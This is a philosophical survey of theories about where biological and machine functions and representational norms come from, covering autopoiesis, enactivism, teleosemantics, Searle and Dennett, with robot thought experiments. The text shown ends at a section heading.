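The parts of this cell set standards for one another. If B turns into C and M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than the cell can repair it. If the membrane lets food in too fast, the cell bursts, and if it lets food in too slowly, the cycle runs down. Barandiaran uses Bickhard's term to say that each part "dynamically presupposes" that the others work at suitable rates.

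Barandiaran contrasts the living cell with a pan of liquid heated from below. Above a certain temperature difference, the liquid forms rolling columns called Bénard cells, which carry heat upward and last as long as the heating continues. Every molecule contributes in the same way. He finds norms only in what he calls organisational emergence, where different parts make different contributions to keeping the whole going. In structural emergence, by contrast, a pattern such as a crystal or a traffic jam follows in a law-like way from the components and their conditions. He admits that the line between the two is not sharp and places self-organising patterns, such as the columns in the pan and some thunderstorms, in between. A candle flame is also hard to place, because melting the wax and drawing in air look like different contributions.

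Barandiaran claims less for emergence than Bickhard does. When someone sifts flour, the size of the holes explains which grains pass through, and tracking each grain would add little. An organism is like a sieve made of the same material that it sifts, since its organisation selects among the small fluctuations of its own parts. This selective role makes the organisation indispensable for explaining what the organism does, but Barandiaran grants that the organisation is nothing more than all the parts and all their relations. A defender of Kim could accept that it is indispensable in this sense.

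Autopoiesis gives the cell as a whole only one standard, which is survival. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that, above 57°C, produces waste faster than it can expel it and so bursts. The cell's network produces itself at both 30°C and 56°C, so by this standard the cell is doing equally well at both temperatures. Yet most people would say a cell at 56°C in warming water is in trouble. Organisms can also be ill or starved and then recover, but if survival is the only standard, these reversible conditions don't count as failures.

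### Adaptivity

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, tried to fill this gap. Autopoiesis supplies only the norm that a cell stay within the set of states in which it is viable. A system is adaptive if, when it is close enough to the edge of that set, it also distinguishes changes that take it toward the edge from changes that take it away, and acts on the difference. It alters its own processes or its dealings with the environment so that it approaches the edge more slowly or begins to move away. If the overheated cell detects the build-up of waste and swims toward cooler water, it is adaptive in this sense.

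An observer could use d(x) to rank the states of any cell, adaptive or not, but the ranking makes no difference to what happens in a cell that cannot regulate itself. Barandiaran and Moreno say that in an adaptive system, good and bad functioning are objective "for the system", because the system detects the difference and compensates for it. They call the goal of a merely autopoietic system implicit and that of an adaptive system explicit.

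This resembles Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance more than his account of error detection, in which a frog can compare an outcome with the one it indicated in advance. An adaptive cell only has to respond to a trend and need not anticipate anything.

Adaptivity alone would not set the cell apart from a thermostat, which also distinguishes a room that is getting too cold from one that is warming up. But a thermostat does not need the room to be at 20 degrees in order to exist. An adaptive system regulates the conditions it depends on, so the two ideas have to work together. The cell's detectors respond to waste rather than to d(x) itself, so a harmless chemical could set them off. If the cell then moved away from good water, it would have regulated itself badly by the standard that V sets. The standard therefore still comes from viability, and regulation lets that standard guide what the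 cell does.

Barandiaran and Egbert find Di Paolo's definition incomplete because it does not specify how close to the edge is close enough or how to measure a tendency. They add that a cell loses its viability once it will die unless its surroundings change, which can be well before it falls apart. They propose measuring how large a change would save such a cell, and they work out this measure in a simulated protocell.

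### Precariousness and sense-making

A system is precarious if its processes would run down without its own continuing activity. Enactivists hold that an organism has something at stake because it is precarious. As Gambarotto and Mossio lay out the argument, precariousness brings need, need brings concern, and concern makes meaning possible.

Sense-making is the activity by which an adaptive system treats features of its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation. The usual example is sucrose, which is food only in relation to an organism whose metabolism can use it, such as a bacterium that swims toward it.

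The step from need to concern is the least secure in the argument. "Need" can mean only that the bacterium will die without sugar, which is a fact about chemistry, while "concern" suggests that the bacterium cares what happens to it. If enactivists mean only that it regulates itself in ways that tend to keep it alive, then concern is another name for adaptivity and adds nothing. If they mean something more, they need evidence that a single cell has it.

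Dormancy raises a different difficulty. Some bacteria form spores that last for years with almost no metabolism, and such a spore is hardly more precarious than a switched-off machine. An enactivist can reply that the spore is a stage in a life that otherwise depends on activity, but then the norm belongs to the whole life cycle and not to the organisation present at a given moment.

Barandiaran uses these ideas to define an agent. An agent must be an identifiable individual, it must be a source of its interaction with its environment, and that interaction must follow a goal or norm. Someone blown over by the wind is not acting, because the movement comes from outside. An epileptic seizure comes from within, but it is not an action because it follows no goal or norm. On his account, a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions because it needs to eat.

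### Closure of constraints

A related group of philosophers and biologists has tried to spell out which kinds of organisation give parts their functions. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno stated the best-known version in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). On their account, a trait has a function in a system if:

1. it contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
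2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait;
3. different parts of the system make different contributions to its maintenance.

The heart meets these conditions, because it keeps blood moving through a body that supplies and repairs it. A tumour fails the first, because it does not help maintain the body that sustains it. An electronic pacemaker fails the second. It helps keep the patient alive, but the patient's body neither makes nor repairs it, so its function comes from its designers. Bickhard's definition is looser, because it requires only that a part or process help the system persist.

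Theories based on natural selection say that hearts have the function of pumping because selection favoured hearts that pumped. Organisational theorists reverse this order of explanation, arguing that selection could favour such hearts only because pumping already served a function in the bodies that had them.

Barandiaran, much like Bickhard, says a part malfunctions when it fails to do what the other parts presuppose. That standard therefore still applies after the part fails, for as long as the rest of the body keeps working, which may be days if the kidneys fail but only minutes if the heart does.

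More recent work describes the organisation in terms of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy while staying largely intact, as a blood vessel does. Constraints wear out, and in an organism each depends on others for its repair or replacement. Organisational theorists call this mutual dependence closure. The water cycle has no purpose because it lacks closure. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea and the sea feeds the clouds, but the sun and gravity drive this loop, and the loop does nothing to maintain either.

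Gambarotto and Mossio see a division of labour between organisational theory and enactivism. On their account, organisational theorists follow Kant in asking how parts can make up a purposive whole, while enactivists take purposive organisms for granted, as Hegel did, and use them to explain perception, behaviour and thought. The division is not strict, and Di Paolo's work on adaptivity belongs to both approaches. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) call the common label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading, because enactivism's main developments extend the original theory of autopoiesis and perhaps depart from it.

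### Habits with norms of their own

Maturana and Varela held that living is already a process of cognition. Di Paolo and others think that mind develops out of life but is not the same thing, partly because so much of what animals do has little to do with staying alive. Losing at chess, for example, is a failure that does no harm to the player's metabolism. Barandiaran and Moreno write that "the mind has a life of its own". They suggest that the opposite of cognitive success is something like a coma, madness or incoherent behaviour, rather than death.

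One proposed mechanism starts with the nervous system. Metabolism builds the nervous system and supplies its energy but does little to determine its activity. A neuron's behaviour is easier to predict from the state of other neurons and the animal's interaction with its surroundings than from the state of the animal's kidneys. Some patterns of neural activity support particular behaviours and also depend on them. If a behaviour stops having its usual sensory results, the pattern that supports it becomes unstable and changes or dissolves.

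Early in development, the parts of the nervous system that monitor the inner body retain a pattern if its effects on the body are good. As patterns become linked in a growing web, each depends more on the others and less on its direct effects on the body. Barandiaran and Moreno suggest that emotion then helps protect the web's coherence as well as the body's health. A new kind of norm appears when behaviour serves to keep the whole web stable.

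Their example is a dog called Coggy, who barks at her owner Phil when he comes home from work smelling different. They argue that she barks because a habit of recognising Phil in a certain way has broken down, not because of a metabolic need or an evolved or learned response. This is weak evidence, because wariness of unfamiliar smells could easily have evolved, even in a dog that is usually friendly to strangers. Barandiaran and Moreno present the mechanism as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody had studied brain dynamics on the scale needed to test it.

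In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran develop the idea into a theory of habits. A habit sustains itself, since each performance makes the next more likely, and an agent's habits support and compete with one another. A habit can also conflict with biological needs. Lighting a cigarette after dinner sustains the habit of smoking but damages the lungs, so if the habit sets a norm, it is not the norm of survival.

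It is less clear that the habit sets a norm. A smoker who quits ends a self-sustaining pattern, and most people would call that a success. Defenders can say that the norm belongs to the agent's whole network of habits, which may hold together better without smoking. But a critic can then ask why it should count as success for a network to persist, a question that already arose for the body.

If the proposal works, norms depend less closely on life. Metabolism would power the patterns without determining what counts as success for them, and something else might power them instead. Barandiaran and Moreno find it awkward that requiring self-construction would rule out genuine cognition in robots. Their alternative is still demanding, because the patterns they describe last only as long as activity sustains them. The floor robot's program doesn't meet this condition, since it stays the same in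 memory whether or not the robot ever runs it.

### Meaning without content

Enactivists and interactivists both begin with self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium, but they disagree about how to describe such a system's failures. When the bacterium swims toward a sugar substitute that cannot feed it, Bickhard says the swimming involves a false predication about the environment, while many enactivists say only that it has gone badly for the bacterium.

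They can still say that the gradient has meaning for it. Barandiaran and Moreno define the meaning of an interaction as its effect on the system's self-maintenance, as evaluated by the parts that regulate the system's behaviour. Such meaning can be good or bad, but it does not represent anything as being the case, so it cannot be true or false. In the notation used for interactivism, an adaptive cell needs no indicated outcome o, and without o there is no set C(a, o) to make an indication true or false.

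Barandiaran and Moreno leave open whether cognition requires representations, while the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that basic minds have no content at all. Someone who agrees with Hutto and Myin can say the bacterium has functional norms without having to derive truth from usefulness. But people have beliefs that can be false, so this position still needs an account of where truth norms come from, and accounts based on metabolism or habit have not yet explained that.

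### The robot in front of the mirror

Most enactivists would say the floor robot made no mistake of its own when it drove into the glass. Its engineers chose the voltage at which it looks for the charger, and a flat battery does not threaten its existence, since the same robot could be recharged after a year in a cupboard. Gambarotto and Mossio report that enactivists tend to deny that machines can enact a world, because artefacts lack the precarious organisation from which need, concern and meaning are supposed to follow. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke criticise robotics on similar grounds.

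The robot's behaviour alone does not support this verdict. Barandiaran adopts the philosopher Denis Walsh's test of goal-directedness, which requires the means to change to suit changing circumstances while the goal stays the same. The floor robot passes, since it takes a different route when someone moves the charger. But on Barandiaran's account, it lacks an organisation that produces both itself and its means of reaching the goal.

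Another reason he gives is that robots depend on other agents for their design and continued existence. Only the dependence for continued existence fits the rest of the theory. The organisational approach bases a system's norms on its present organisation and not on its history, which Barandiaran and Egbert present as an advantage. On that view, having been designed by engineers cannot disqualify a machine from having norms of its own. A machine that produced and repaired its own parts would have to count as having them, whoever had built the first one.

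Villalobos and Dewhurst (2018), who are sympathetic to enactivism, argue in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* that a physical Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, meets two enactive criteria of autonomy. The first is operational closure, meaning that the system's processes depend on one another in a closed network. The second is structural determinism, meaning that the system's own structure determines how it responds to a disturbance. A system can meet both criteria without having anything to lose, so an enactivist can accept the argument and still deny that the machine has needs. Villalobos and Dewhurst also briefly suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine, which would more directly challenge the claim that machines cannot have norms of their own.

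## Teleosemantics: norms come from a history of selection

Teleosemantic theories derive the standards for representations from the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use them, and most derive those functions from selection. Hearts are supposed to pump because earlier hearts pumped, which helped the animals that had them leave descendants with hearts. On this view, a machine's functions depend on how it came to be built as it is. It could therefore have functions that it might fail to perform even if it were switched off, could not repair itself and had nothing to lose.

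### Proper functions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave this idea its best-known form in a book of 1984. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers a short version. Roughly, an item has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed F, partly because of the properties it shares with them, and it exists because they performed F.
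2. It comes from a device that has F as a proper function and that normally performs F by producing items of this kind.

The second condition covers new things that have no ancestors, such as a can opener of an entirely new design. The can opener can get its function from its maker's intention, and Millikan holds that intentions have proper functions too.

Neither condition mentions what the item can do now, so an item can have a function it can't perform. A heart too diseased to pump is still a copy of hearts that pumped. Millikan thinks that theories based on present abilities get such cases wrong. Resemblance to working can openers doesn't explain why a broken one still has its function, since driftwood can resemble an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a new principle is still a can opener, though it may not work and may resemble no earlier one. Nor is a function what typical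 members of a kind do, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate.

Theories based on present abilities also need an account of normal conditions. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or without oxygen. Millikan suggests that we look for the conditions mice were in when their dispositions helped them survive, which brings in history anyway. Normal conditions cannot be average ones, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, where the remaining mouse would be disposed mainly to explode. History also helps to explain how the symbol COW could keep its meaning on a dark night, because a mechanism keeps its proper function in bad conditions.

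One objection is that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so the meaning of "function" cannot involve natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition is a theoretical one, not a description of what people have in mind when they use the word. She compares it to the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which is correct even though people recognised water long before they knew any chemistry.

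### What the user of a representation needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Millikan's theory as one in which a representation is a message from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. For example, when a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are consumers. In an animal's head, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a system that controls movement.

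The content of the splash is the condition that explains why diving after a splash helped beavers survive and reproduce on the past occasions when it did. That condition is danger nearby, so a splash is false if there is no danger nearby, whatever caused it.

Such a signal need not be reliable. Suppose that an unnecessary dive costs a beaver one unit of energy, and that a dive in real danger brings a benefit worth 100 units. If p is the probability of danger given a splash, diving pays on average when

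100p > 1 − p,

which holds whenever p is greater than 1/101. Selection could thus favour diving even if almost 99 per cent of splashes were false alarms, and the splashes would still mean danger. On the correspondence account they would mean whatever harmless event usually set them off.

Millikan also explains how a signal can have content that no earlier signal had. Honeybees that have found nectar perform a dance, and the length and direction of one part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar. In the past, bees that followed such dances benefited when this correspondence held. The same correspondence gives today's dance its content, even if no earlier dance pointed to the same field.

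### Dretske on learning

Dretske first tried to explain content through information alone, and later added functions. On his revised theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can therefore misrepresent by failing to indicate what it is supposed to indicate, even though indication cannot be false.

Dretske tested the proposal on ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which align with the earth's magnetic field and so direct them down into sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can make them swim upward to their deaths. Dretske saw that whether this is a natural case of misrepresentation depends on which of two equally good descriptions of the magnets' function we use. The magnets have misrepresented the direction of sediment without oxygen if they are supposed to indicate that, but they have made no mistake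 if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both effects, because the bacteria find the sediment by following the field.

A second sense would not settle what the bacteria's inner state represents. If they could also find the sediment by detecting dim light, the state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light" rather than the sediment. Dretske proposed in 1986 that determinate content requires an ability to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. With that ability, there is no fixed list of nearby stimuli that the state could represent instead of the distant thing.

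In this theory, learning by conditioning can give a state a function without anyone intending it, whereas Dretske's earlier account relied on a teacher to make sure that only cows triggered COW. For example, an animal comes to respond to a rustle in the grass because food has followed the rustle before.

The requirement seems too strong for perception, since innate sensory systems can apparently misrepresent things without any learning. Dretske later dropped it for content in general but kept it for content that explains behaviour. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure suggest a better theory. One difficulty is that selection can favour a signal, such as the beaver's splash, that hardly ever indicates danger in Dretske's strict sense, which requires the probability of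 danger given the signal to be one.

### The frog and the fly

Interactivism left open whether a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong, because it is unclear which outcome the frog indicates. A teleosemanticist does not need to know what the frog anticipates. The frog's visual system sends a signal, the system that controls its tongue responds, and the teleosemanticist asks what selection favoured.

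Lettvin and colleagues found in 1959 that a frog will starve among motionless food but will leap at any small object that moves like an insect or a worm. They recorded from nerve fibres that they thought drove this behaviour. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* (Richmond, 2025) recounts that the fibres kept responding to a stimulus with only the rough size and shape of a fly, but not when it stopped moving against the background. Later researchers used cardboard cutouts to get similar results from toads.

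These findings do not settle what the signal represents. On Millikan's account it represents frog food, because the tongue's response helped earlier frogs only when there was food in front of them. The philosopher Karen Neander held that a sensory state represents whatever its sensory system has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. On her account the signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving. Manolo Martínez argues that the signal represents something closer to "fly", since belonging to a natural kind explains why the visible and nutritional features so often occur together.

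| Content of the signal | Fly | Small edible beetle | Moving pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | true | true | false | false |
| Fly | true | false | false | false |
| Something small, dark and moving | true | true | true | false |

Fodor thought that an appeal to selection could not decide between such candidates. If all the small, dark, moving things around a frog were flies, and all the flies were small, dark and moving, it would be equally correct to say that selection favoured catching flies or that it favoured catching small, dark, moving things. Even where the two groups differ, the frog's detector helped by responding to moving specks, which led the frog to catch them, get nourishment and then have offspring, and selection favoured that whole chain of effects.

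Each way of choosing a link has a drawback. Neander's choice suits the science of vision, in which the brain represents the surface features of things before anything deeper. It does less well with thoughts about things that cannot cause them, such as tomorrow, though she offered it only for perception. Millikan's choice can attribute to a creature thoughts about things it could never recognise. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind animals, the kimu, in which a mutation produces an inner state in response to red. They enjoy the state and climb a hill each morning to see the red sky, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's account the state represents the absence of predators, even if no living kimu has seen a predator and the kimu would walk straight into a group of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this, pointing out that nutritional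 value is invisible too, so if a tortoise could represent only what causes its perceptions, it could never think that there was food ahead.

Another worry is that defining content by what the consumer needs puts too much into it. A fly doesn't benefit a frog if it carries a disease or if a crow is nearby, so the signal might have to mean "healthy food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the producer limits the content, because the visual system could have the function of signalling that no crow is nearby only if something reaching the frog's eyes carried that information.

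Some philosophers accept that the frog's signal has no single exact content. Bergman compares this indeterminacy to vagueness and sees no reason to think human beliefs share it. Even so, the signal is sometimes false on all three candidate contents, as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand. A history of selection can therefore determine that a state is in error without determining exactly what the state represents.

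### Shea's three sources of function

Natural selection works on populations over generations, but a child can learn something wrong in an afternoon. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore allows three processes to give a system functions. In his terms, an outcome is "stabilised" if producing it helped earlier systems of that kind reproduce, if the system learned to produce it through feedback, or if producing it helped an individual organism stay alive. Shea adopts the idea that contributions to persistence can ground functions, but he counts only those that have actually occurred.

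A stabilised outcome must also be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature drops fails this test, but one that also responds to fading light barely passes. The system must also produce the outcome through internal states that carry information about its surroundings or mirror their structure. These states represent the conditions that explain how the system achieves the outcome.

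The three processes can produce different functions. A male spider may have the function of mating even though the female will eat him, because males that mated left more offspring. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires a function that helps neither its survival nor its reproduction. Shea accepts both as functions, though he thinks that representation explains most when the processes support the same function.

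Shea rejects functions that depend on what an outcome would do in the future. Almost anything would help an organism in some circumstance, so there would be far too many functions. And future benefits, unlike past ones, cannot explain why an organism behaves as it does now.

### Two robots with one controller

None of these accounts of selection and learning requires metabolism. Engineers could start with a hundred robot controllers whose settings are random. They run each one for an hour in a room with a lamp above a charger, copy the ten that finish with the most charge, make small random changes to the copies, and repeat. After many rounds, the surviving controllers steer toward the lamp. The engineers may not know what any setting does. Each internal state has the function of doing whatever earlier states of its kind did that led to the copying, and this is a fact about causes that doesn't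 depend on anyone's interpretation.

The engineers could even be mistaken about the function. If driving used so much power that the robots with the most charge were the ones that stayed still, the controllers' function would be to save power, even though the engineers had hoped for robots that find chargers.

Learning within a single controller fits the theory slightly less well, because training adjusts the controller's settings without copying anything. But Justin Garson argues that selection requires only that some things last longer than others because of what they do, and Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of norms in its own right. Some philosophers now extend this reasoning to language models.

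Now suppose, in a case similar to one Shea uses, that an earthquake in a workshop throws parts together into a second robot with exactly the same controller as one of the trained robots. Both robots detect the lamp's reflection in a mirror and drive into the glass. The trained robot has failed, because its predecessors' controllers spread by reaching the charger and it didn't reach it. The chance robot has only hit a mirror, since nothing about it makes reaching the charger a success.

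If a fault makes both robots steer 15 degrees to the right of the lamp, the trained robot is malfunctioning. The chance robot has only changed where it goes, since no fact about it makes the lamp the right destination. If a technician copies the trained controller's file into a third robot, that robot has the functions immediately, because its controller was copied from the trained one and doesn't just happen to match it.

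The chance robot can acquire functions if it can learn. If reaching the charger strengthens whatever behaviour got it there, reaching the charger soon becomes something the robot is supposed to do. It is less clear whether the robot could acquire functions without learning. Shea describes a machine that gains a function because recharging has kept it running, but his definition lets only organisms gain functions by persisting.

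The theory also separates the truth of the trained robot's state from the robot's success. Suppose that on Millikan's account the state means that the charger is straight ahead. The state is false if the robot reaches the contacts by a lucky bounce, because that kind of success does not explain why earlier controllers spread. It is true if only corroded contacts keep the robot from recharging. If someone puts a second blinking lamp in a corner without a charger and the robot heads for it, the state is false on Millikan's account, but on Neander's it would mean only that such a lamp is ahead, and it would be true.

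Barandiaran and Egbert compare the norms that evolution sets on this view with those that a designer imposes on an artefact. In both cases the norm comes from outside the system's present organisation. Nobody intended the norms that natural selection sets for hearts, but engineers deliberately choose which controllers to copy, so the comparison is harder to reject for trained robots than for frogs. A teleosemanticist can answer that the robot would keep its function even if the engineers lost interest in chargers, because the history of copying would not change.

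### The duplicate lion

Bickhard's main objection uses a case of Millikan's. A lion suddenly pops into existence, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo. The zoo lion's heart has the function of pumping blood, and the new lion's heart has no function at all. Bickhard admits that a counterintuitive result is not enough to refute a theory, but he thinks that this one exposes a deeper problem:

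1. The two lions are now in the same physical state.
2. Only a thing's present state can cause anything.
3. The two lions therefore have the same causal powers.
4. Only one of them has organs with functions.
5. Having a function, in this sense, therefore makes no causal difference.

He concludes that Millikan has not given a naturalistic account of any function that matters causally.

A defender can accept that the lion's history does not help move its blood. The present state of the heart explains how the blood moves, but not why the lion has a pump in its chest. The pumping of earlier hearts explains that. The new lion has a pump only by coincidence. Biologists use other historical categories too. A perfect duplicate of a cub would not be the lioness's offspring, but nobody concludes from this that being someone's offspring is not a natural fact.

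Bickhard could answer that the earlier pumping explains everything here, and that calling it a function adds nothing. This is a fair point about causes, but a standard does not have to cause anything to apply. On his own account, the robot's indication is already false before the robot sets off toward the mirror, even though it is the glass, not the falsity, that stops the robot. So the argument shows that historical functions are not extra forces inside an organism, and Millikan never needed them to be.

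### The duplicate person

The result is harder to accept when the duplicate is a person. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a freak accident in a swamp produced an exact copy of him, which he called Swampman. Millikan says such a double "falls under no norms", so it would not be making a mistake if it announced that seven times eight is 54. The double might also be conscious. If it has a sensation of red, then presumably something seems red to it, and that already appears to be a representation. Teleosemanticists have to deny either that consciousness depends only on a creature's present physical state or that consciousness requires representation.

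Millikan replies that the double resembles a thinker the way fool's gold resembles gold. Scientific categories group things that are alike for a reason. Real people are alike because they share a history, but the double is like them only by accident, so intuitions about it do not show what representation is.

Richmond agrees that the double is not a reliable example of a thing with representations, but he still uses it in a thought experiment. He imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and the double to another, without telling either laboratory which one it has. Both would study memory and navigation with the same methods, and their models would predict equally well. So explanations that use representations do not seem to depend on a history of selection. Similarly, if an animal performs a task just as well without a certain part of its brain, that suggests the part was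 not contributing. Frances Egan has made a related objection to Shea, that on his account contents explain nothing.

Shea's view suggests that without a history there is no success or failure for the laboratory to explain. Richmond replies that cognitive scientists explain patterns of behaviour, such as finding one's way more often than chance would predict, and need not describe these as successes in any sense that involves selection. If he is right, history is not needed to predict or explain what the double does. But a pattern does not by itself set a standard, so even if the laboratory found that the double reaches the door nine times out of ten, it would still need a reason to call the tenth attempt a mistake.

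Shea's version reduces the problem, because the double would begin to acquire functions as soon as it learned from feedback or did something that kept it alive. Richmond answers that the laboratory could test the double before either happened. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by letting functions depend on what would contribute to an organism's fitness, but his proposal faces Shea's objection that far too many things would do so.

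### Errors that nobody detects

Bickhard's other objection is that an organism has no access to its ancestors' history, so content fixed by that history could not help it find its own mistakes. The simplest reply is that an organism can be in error without detecting it. A kidney can fail without registering the failure, and a frog that swallows a pellet can be wrong about it and never find out.

Millikan traces the demand for access to an old assumption that people are fully conscious of their own purposes. As she notes, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had argued that what people mean by their words depends partly on the world around them. She suggests that if meaning can depend on relations to things outside the head, it could also depend on relations to the past.

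An organism can also detect errors without consulting its history, because it needs only a signal that tends to occur when something has gone wrong. Selection could favour robots that stop and search again when the voltage at their contacts fails to rise, and the voltage check would then have a proper function of its own. This is the comparison of expected and actual outcomes that Bickhard describes, except that the norm comes from past selection. The robot would have no record of what its earlier controllers did, but Bickhard's robot has no list of the rooms in which its indication is true either.

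## Interpreters, designers and communities as the source of norms

Teleosemanticists hold that hearts would have the function of pumping blood even if nobody had ever thought about them. The philosopher John Searle denies this in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), arguing that functions exist only relative to people who value something. Other philosophers also look outside the individual system for its norms, either to the people who design or interpret it or to a community that holds its members to account.

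### Functions that people assign

Searle distinguishes intrinsic features of the world from observer-relative ones. An object may have a certain mass and be made partly of wood and partly of metal, whatever anyone thinks of it. But it is a screwdriver only because people made it to be one, or use or regard it as one. Someone who called it a spoon would still be wrong, so its being a screwdriver is not a matter of opinion. As a rough test, Searle asks whether a feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. He makes an exception for mental states, which he counts as intrinsic features of the people who have them.

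A heart intrinsically pumps blood, and this intrinsically helps to keep an animal alive. But Searle thinks that when biologists call pumping the heart's function, they rely on a value they already hold, that survival is good. If people held other values, the causal facts would be the same but the functions would differ. If people thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the noisier heart would be the better one. If they valued death above all, cancer would have the function of speeding it.

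Searle therefore argues that anyone who thinks functions are intrinsic faces a dilemma. If they define functions by causes alone, functions are just causes, and nothing makes a weak heart worse than a strong one. If they define functions by their contribution to something good, such as survival, the value comes from us. He also objects that on accounts like Millikan's, colds would have the function of spreading cold germs, because colds would not exist if they didn't spread those germs.

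A defender can accept something close to this. Sneezing may well serve a function for the virus but not for the patient, like the heartbeat of Bickhard's parasite. The dilemma is harder to answer, but it assumes that a standard of success has to express a value, which teleosemanticists usually don't claim. They call a kidney defective if it can't do what earlier kidneys were selected for, and even someone who wanted all kidneys to fail could agree that a particular kidney was defective.

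If Searle is right, Bickhard and Millikan have the order of explanation backwards, because they explain truth in terms of function, and functions already depend on minds. Searle therefore has to take the intentionality of minds as basic and find a source for it other than function.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that any intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he does everything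 a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands no Chinese.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Searle assumes here that if a system inside a person understood Chinese, the person would too, which defenders of the reply deny.

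Another reply is that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot that could see and move. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some of the symbols he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. By this argument, the floor robot's signals are not about the charger, the lamp or anything else, and its collision with the mirror is a mistake only for its engineers and owners.

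The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had reached a similar conclusion about machines in the 1920s. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) recounts his view that a machine follows human rules, because people built the rules in and only people can change them. This is less clear for robots that learn, since even their designers may be unable to interpret the resulting rules.

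Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He holds that the brain produces intentionality through its causal powers, and that an artificial machine would need equivalent powers. It might have them with a different chemistry, but he considers this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

But he does not say which powers matter, so engineers could not use his account to test a new machine. His account also does not explain why a brain state has one truth condition and not another. If cows usually cause a brain state and horses sometimes cause it in the dark, the disjunction problem arises again, because saying that the brain gives the state its meaning does not explain why it means "cow" rather than "cow or horse".

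Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, goes further and argues that even running a program is observer-relative. By the usual definition, he says, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. We could exclude the wall by requiring the right causal connections, since in a real computer a different keystroke would have led to a different next state. Searle grants that a tighter definition might work, but he still insists that a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it that way.

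*Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* examines several of Searle's arguments that computation is observer-relative and concludes that they need not trouble a realist about computation. An engineer's choice of which voltage to call 1 doesn't affect which voltages cause which. Even if the realist is right that a robot's computations are intrinsic to it, they might not be about anything.

### A vending machine in Panama

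The philosopher Daniel Dennett agrees that simple artefacts have only derived intentionality. He denies that people have any other kind.

His main example is the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the tester enters a physical state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also put it into Q. Q counts as an error when a slug causes it only because the people who built and use the tester want it to detect quarters. No law of physics makes it a quarter detector rather than a detector of quarters and slugs.

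Now someone moves the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that American mints made for Panama between 1966 and 1984 used the same metal stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish them. A quarter-balboa puts the tester into the same physical state that a US quarter does. But accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is an error, even though nothing inside the tester has changed.

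According to Dennett, the status of the first coin the machine accepts in Panama depends on how the machine got there. If the local soft-drink franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is already its function, and the first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though people may soon find a use for it. Even if the machine had a counter that still showed ten years of American coins, the counter would not reveal a deeper fact about what the machine was really detecting.

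Many philosophers would accept all this about vending machines but not about people. Dennett therefore imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet inhabited by "schmorses", which look just like horses but are a different kind of animal. Fodor, Searle and Dretske would hold that when Jones sees one, there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes it is a horse or rightly believes it is a schmorse, even if nobody can discover that fact. Dennett thinks Jones's case is like the tester's and that there may be no such fact.

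Dennett gives another example, in which a tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. The gas has always been methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call it glug too. Nothing in their past usage or present dispositions determines whether "glug" means methane or any gas of the same chemical family. He concludes that until someone teaches them chemistry, there is no answer to whether they have made a mistake.

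### A robot to guard a sleeper

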